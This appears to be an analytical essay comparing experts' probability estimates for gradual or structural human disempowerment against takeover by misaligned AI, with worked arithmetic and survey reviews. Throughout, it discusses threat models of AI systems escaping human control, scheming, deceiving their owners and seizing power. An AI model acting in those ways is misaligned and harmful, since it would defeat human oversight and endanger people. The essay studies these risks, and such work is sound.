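If the prices of manufactured goods stay the same, people in the last row can buy 200 times as many of them as people in the first. But if they need a fifth of the land to grow food, they starve, because people whose share of income is below about 1.2% can't rent that much land even if they spend everything on it. A small share of a rich economy is enough to buy things that machines can make more of, but it may not be enough to buy things they can't, such as land. Food that needs much less land would help a great deal.

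The table applies only to people who don't own the land. If people owned all the land and had no other income, the rent would give them about 9% of all income, and they could still use half the land themselves. Growth alone can't push them below that while AI-run companies keep spending a twentieth of their income on land. People would first have to sell the land, or lose it through taxes, fraud or force. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues against relying on ownership to keep humanity in charge, though it accepts that people might live well as owners of an AI economy.

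Kulveit and colleagues describe another route, in which markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people need because human customers have too small a share of the economy. A falling share alone wouldn't cause this. If a medicine factory costs £1 billion a year to run and people will pay £2 billion for its products, it makes a profit whether people have half the world's income or a thousandth. It would close only if people became poorer in absolute terms, or if another use of its site, energy or equipment were more profitable.

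Pollution could cause a catastrophe without changing anyone's income, because even rich people can't buy clean air if nobody can supply it. This is the route in the Production Web scenario, but it requires coordination to keep failing until the end, even when everyone can see the damage.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* listed three conditions that would make the worst outcomes much less likely: AI systems are honest enough for their owners to prevent serious deception, they don't get strong property rights until people are confident in their values, and there is no global war that risks destroying humanity or consumes all its resources. Under these conditions, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could change course. The commenter thought any of these conditions would be difficult to restore once lost.

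Without the first condition, the scenario would again involve misaligned AI, and without the third, coordination would have failed disastrously. Strong property rights for AI are the most distinctive danger here, since an AI that owns land can legally keep people off it. But people would have to grant those rights, and it isn't obvious why competition would force them to.

Even a collapse wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Grace and Young mention that powerful countries today don't usually wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.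 This is limited reassurance, because colonial rulers often needed local workers, whereas under the lost-leverage premise AI wouldn't need people.

Mowshowitz thinks humans probably wouldn't survive long after gradually handing power to AI, even if each AI were aligned with its user. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a separate claim that needs its own argument. People live in many places and circumstances, so the argument has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Unlike the loss of a job or a vote, pollution of the whole atmosphere could make them fail everywhere.

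Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment as a possible existential outcome, even if people survive and prosper. On that definition, the structural chain can end in catastrophe without anyone starving. The argument then depends much more on irreversibility, since people who have delegated nearly everything may still be able to replace their AI systems or take decisions back. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way of regaining control would fail.

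## Are structural catastrophes thought more or less likely than takeover by misaligned AI?

Few people have tried to estimate the chance of such a permanent loss, and fewer still have given separate estimates for the structural and agentic chains. Most give a single figure, their *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

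Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his explanation that this figure combines the risk from the AI itself with the risk from people, organisations and nation states, so it doesn't show which he considers larger. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to interpret because it covers only takeover by misaligned AI. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route at about 5% by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10%.

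### Who has given both numbers?

Critch estimates the probability of both kinds of catastrophe in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. In 2024 he saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first very capable AI systems and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, in which the economy gradually stops serving people. The two figures don't overlap, so his total was 85%. He placed most of the first risk before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

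Critch's ranking depends on that long window. When a reader asked about extinction within the next decade, he replied that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the more likely cause. He also counts mixed cases as loss of control, so if an AI escaped human control and then built an economy with no place for people, the resulting deaths would fall under the 35%.

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of these 46 percentage points, 22 are for AI takeover, with 15 for takeover by systems that people build and 7 for takeover by later systems that AI builds. Another 9 points are for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The last 15 are for other mistakes during a period of rapid change, such as creating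 a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy". Christiano warned that his numbers vary from day to day and are precise to only about half a significant figure.

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was much more optimistic. The reviewer gave a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about an 8% chance of people using AI to bring about the same result in other ways in the near future. The review also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who gave 1–40% for takeover and no number for the other dangers he listed.

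In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at about 40%, and the chance of takeover by a scheming AI at about 10% once developers had taken precautions.

| | Misaligned AI | Other routes | What the other routes include | Endpoint and time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | 50% | Industrial dehumanization | Extinction by about 2050 |
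| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | War, terrorism, dystopia, unwise commitments | Irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI |
| Book reviewer | 2.6% | About 8% | Any other use of AI, including deliberate misuse | Extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future |
| Commenter | 10% | 40% | Gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power, loss of democracy | Not stated |

All four consider the other routes more likely than takeover, but only Critch's second number is purely structural. Christiano's 24 points, for example, include terrorism. If more than 2 of them come from deliberate misuse or other non-structural causes, he considers takeover more likely than structural catastrophe. The reviewer's ranking is a little less sensitive to this, since it would hold as long as at least a third of the 8% were structural.

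People who estimate both risks may be unusually worried about the less familiar one. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, estimated the risk of takeover alone at about 35% within ten years. He called takeover the main reason he expects enormous loss of life in that period.

Others who study gradual disempowerment decline to estimate the two risks separately. When Wiblin asked David Duvenaud in August 2025 for a breakdown between sudden and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave only a total, a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values is gone by 2100. 80,000 Hours gives no probability in its profile of gradual disempowerment, and says the risk is hard to separate from that of power-seeking AI.

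### What is left if takeover doesn't happen?

A gradual catastrophe can't happen to people whom an AI has already wiped out, so any estimate of its probability depends on the probability assigned to takeover. Someone who gives takeover a 95% chance can give structural catastrophe at most 5%, even if they are sure that people would gradually lose control if no takeover happened.

To see how dangerous someone thinks the structural chain is in itself, divide by the chance that takeover doesn't happen:

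P(structural catastrophe, given no takeover) = P(structural catastrophe) / (1 − P(takeover))

For Critch, that is 50 / 65, or about 77%. The same formula applied to everything outside takeover gives 24 / 78, or about 31%, for Christiano and 8 / 97.4, or about 8%, for the book reviewer.

Critch's original figures of 35% for loss of control and 50% for industrial dehumanization imply that, if humanity survives the first risk, it has about a 77% chance of being killed by the second. Out of 1,000 possible futures, loss of control kills everyone in 350, and industrial dehumanization kills everyone in 500 of the remaining 650. If a technical breakthrough prevented every loss of control and changed nothing else, and the 350 rescued futures were like the other 650, industrial dehumanization would still kill everyone in about 269 of them. Only 81 would be saved.

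| | Total risk as estimated | Total risk if takeover never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | 85% | 77% |
| Christiano | 46% | 31% |
| Book reviewer | 10.6% | 8.2% |

Preventing takeover alone would hardly reduce the total risk by Critch's estimates, but would remove about a third of it by Christiano's. This helps to explain why Critch works on healthcare companies even though he thinks there is a one in three chance that an early AI system kills everyone.

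The calculation is rougher for Christiano because he assigns 7 percentage points to takeovers "further down the line", which might come after another disaster had already struck. Leaving those out gives 24 / 85, or 28%, which is about the same.

### Why the two risks rise together

Countries that can't agree to slow down a dangerous AI project will probably also struggle to agree on keeping people in the economy. If so, the futures in which misaligned AI takes over tend to be ones in which a structural catastrophe would have been likely even if the takeover had been prevented.

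Suppose that governments coordinate well in half of 1,000 futures and badly in the other half. Where they coordinate well, takeover happens in 10% of futures, and a structural catastrophe in 10% of the rest. Where they coordinate badly, the figures are 30% and 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

| | Good coordination | Bad coordination | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 50 | 150 | 200 |
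| Structural catastrophe | 45 | 210 | 255 |
| Neither | 405 | 140 | 545 |

Of the 800 futures without takeover, 255 (32%) end in a structural catastrophe. If people prevented takeover in the other 200 futures, 95 of those would later end in a structural catastrophe. This is more than the 64 expected from the 32% average, because three quarters of those futures have bad coordination. Preventing every takeover would therefore reduce the total number of catastrophes from 455 to 350. Making governments coordinate well everywhere would reduce it to 190, even with no progress on alignment.

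If Critch's two risks are linked like this, preventing loss of control would save fewer than 81 futures in 1,000, and better coordination would be more valuable than either estimate alone suggests.

The speed of AI progress probably links the risks too. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters explained that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. That would make it harder to catch a misaligned system and to find a new role for people whose work AI has taken over.

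One risk can also directly increase the other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI can weaken a society's protection against sudden catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. One of Kulveit's co-authors said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes takeover more likely. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a combination, in which people gradually give up some of their influence and then fail at alignment, unless a faster takeover happens first. Whether to classify that future as disempowerment or takeover is largely arbitrary, which may be why he wouldn't give a breakdown.

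*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly also make it easier for people to misuse. If this effect is large, using such techniques to prevent takeover would raise the risk from Critch's successionists above 77%. Honest AI advisers could lower both risks by warning people about them. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

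The reviewer's 2.6% comes from five steps, each of which has to go wrong:

1. People build superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
3. More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
4. No near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down (40%).
5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The method is correct if each number assumes that all the earlier steps have already gone wrong, and the reviewer says he meant them that way. But it is hard to fully imagine those earlier failures when estimating each number. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than he expected, and he should be more worried about the sophisticated methods too.

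For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each kind of method has a 5% chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 55% chance if it is hard. Each then fails 30% of the time on average, as the reviewer says, but both fail together 15% of the time, not the 9% that multiplying their separate chances gives. His total would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. The reviewer notes that even someone who is 90% sure of each of the five steps ends up at only 59%. Splitting the same argument into ten steps at 90% each would lower the estimate to 35%. Each new step should get a higher probability than the step it came from, but people easily forget to make this adjustment.

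The structural chain has the same problem. Anyone who gave each of its five premises 60% and multiplied them would get about 8%. But people who have no leverage and can't reach an agreement have few ways to recover or protect themselves, so irreversibility and harm are more likely once the other three premises hold. If those two each have a 90% chance in that case, and the other three stay at 60%, the result is about 17%.

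The error can also run in the other direction. An AI good enough to win most contests may also be good enough to help rivals negotiate, as Christiano and Greenblatt expect. If that lowers the chance of failed coordination from 60% to 40%, the estimate falls to about 12%. People who agree on the probability of each premise taken alone can therefore get 8%, 12% or 17% from the same chain.

### What surveys have found

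The most direct survey on the question is now old. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

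- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, as in Part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in Part 1 of the same essay.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" got 20%. These are shares of the total risk, so they don't measure its size. The median respondent gave 50% to the first three scenarios combined, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett describe as the ones with powerful misaligned AI. But the third, proxy optimisation, can also belong to the structural chain. Critch's Production Web came out the year after the survey, so anyone who had something like it in mind would have had to choose "other".

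Respondents disagreed widely, and for each scenario at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. They also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (complete certainty).

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge that the scenarios weren't clearly exclusive. A war might start because AI systems were seeking influence, and respondents could count it under either scenario or both. Some may have double counted, since the average answers were between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for all others combined, which adds up to between 100% and 115%. The survey is decent evidence that specialists in 2020 had no favourite scenario, but it doesn't show whether they thought the structural or the agentic chains were more likely.

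Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offer what looks like a current comparison. They questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks:

| | If nothing more is done | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
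|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

The first two rows are almost equal, but they don't compare the two chains. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. That race could end in takeover by a misaligned AI, so one disaster might belong in both rows. A "catastrophe" could also mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of the end of humanity. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated each row.

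The right-hand column is a little more informative because it shows that experts expected ordinary precautions to reduce the risk from racing at least as much as the risk from misalignment. That doesn't suggest they consider competition unstoppable, though Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks have more room to fall.

Most other recent surveys don't distinguish between routes to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave one figure for all AI-related catastrophes, and some of its forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They wanted the field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and very slightly less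 on misaligned AI. This may reflect which problem they considered neglected more than which they considered likely. A critic also complained that the organisers had invited people who already had similar outlooks.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models to estimate that risk, and their median answer was 10%. Asked for the main cause, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time and competition 10% of the time. These answers are poor evidence about the real risks, since the models were trained on published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts. They probably do reflect what people write about the subject, where rogue AI gets most of the attention. The options also favoured loss of control, because Kauk's description of rogue AI included systems that optimise flawed objectives,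 which would cover Christiano's proxy story.

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median answer was 5% and their average was 16%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Which differences are real?

Some of the widest gaps between forecasts arise because forecasters count different outcomes. Critch and Shlegeris both give 35% for losing control to AI, but Critch means extinction and Shlegeris means takeover. Greenblatt guesses that takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Combined with Shlegeris's 35%, that implies a roughly 9% risk of extinction from takeover. Christiano similarly expects only half of takeovers to kill most people.

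Values can affect an estimate even more. Duvenaud gave 70–80% on the assumption that it would be a disaster if competition replaced humanity with other beings, however interesting their lives were. When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if such a future counted as good, Duvenaud said 5–10%, mostly from the risk that a single stable power would lock in the wrong values. His prediction about who wins the competition is the same in both cases.

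The gap between Critch's 77% and Christiano's 31% looks more like a real disagreement about the world. Christiano's category is broader, since it includes terrorism and dystopias in which nobody dies, so his figure for Critch's scenario alone must be lower than 31%. Their time windows are also fairly close. Critch expected very capable AI by about 2029 and thought humanity's fate would probably be sealed by 2040, which is roughly the ten years that Christiano allows. The gap fits their 2021 argument, in which Christiano thought owners with aligned AI could protect themselves cheaply and Critch thought they would fail to agree on how to do it.

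People also disagree about how easily humanity could avoid takeover. One commenter on Critch's 2024 post agreed with him that early loss of control needn't be the larger danger, partly because overseeing the first powerful systems might be technically easy. The commenter also expected people to be frightened enough to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Another replied that the leaders of the big AI companies were excited about rapid self-improvement and were working towards it. The book reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment, while by his account Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance near zero, a gap that differing definitions don't explain.
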